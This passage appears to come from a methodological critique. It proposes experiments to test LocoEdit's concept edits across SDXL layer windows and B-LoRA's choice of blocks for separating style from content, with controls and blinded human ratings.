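A thorough test of LocoEdit would take fairly little compute, because each edit has a closed-form solution. An experimenter could edit each of the 66 five-layer windows in SDXL for ten concepts. For each edit, they could generate 20 pictures of the edited concept and 20 of closely related concepts, which LocoEdit is most likely to damage, for a total of 26,400 pictures. Plotting removal of the edited concept against damage to the related ones would show whether the window LocoGen selects is the best, only better than average, or no better than its neighbours.

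The same experiment could apply each edit at the wrong location, such as a style edit in the object window. If the edits worked equally well there, the advantage would come from editing few layers, wherever they were. Six of the 66 windows lie entirely within the middle block, so the experiment would also show whether anything can be removed from that block.

B-LoRA needs a separate test, because the blocks that work best for training may differ from those that work best for LocoEdit. LoRA weights of equal rank would give each of the six inner blocks the same capacity. The test would train all 15 pairs of these blocks on the 50 combinations of objects and styles that Frenkel and colleagues already use, and people would judge the results without knowing which blocks produced them. This would provide a measurement in place of their two grids of examples.
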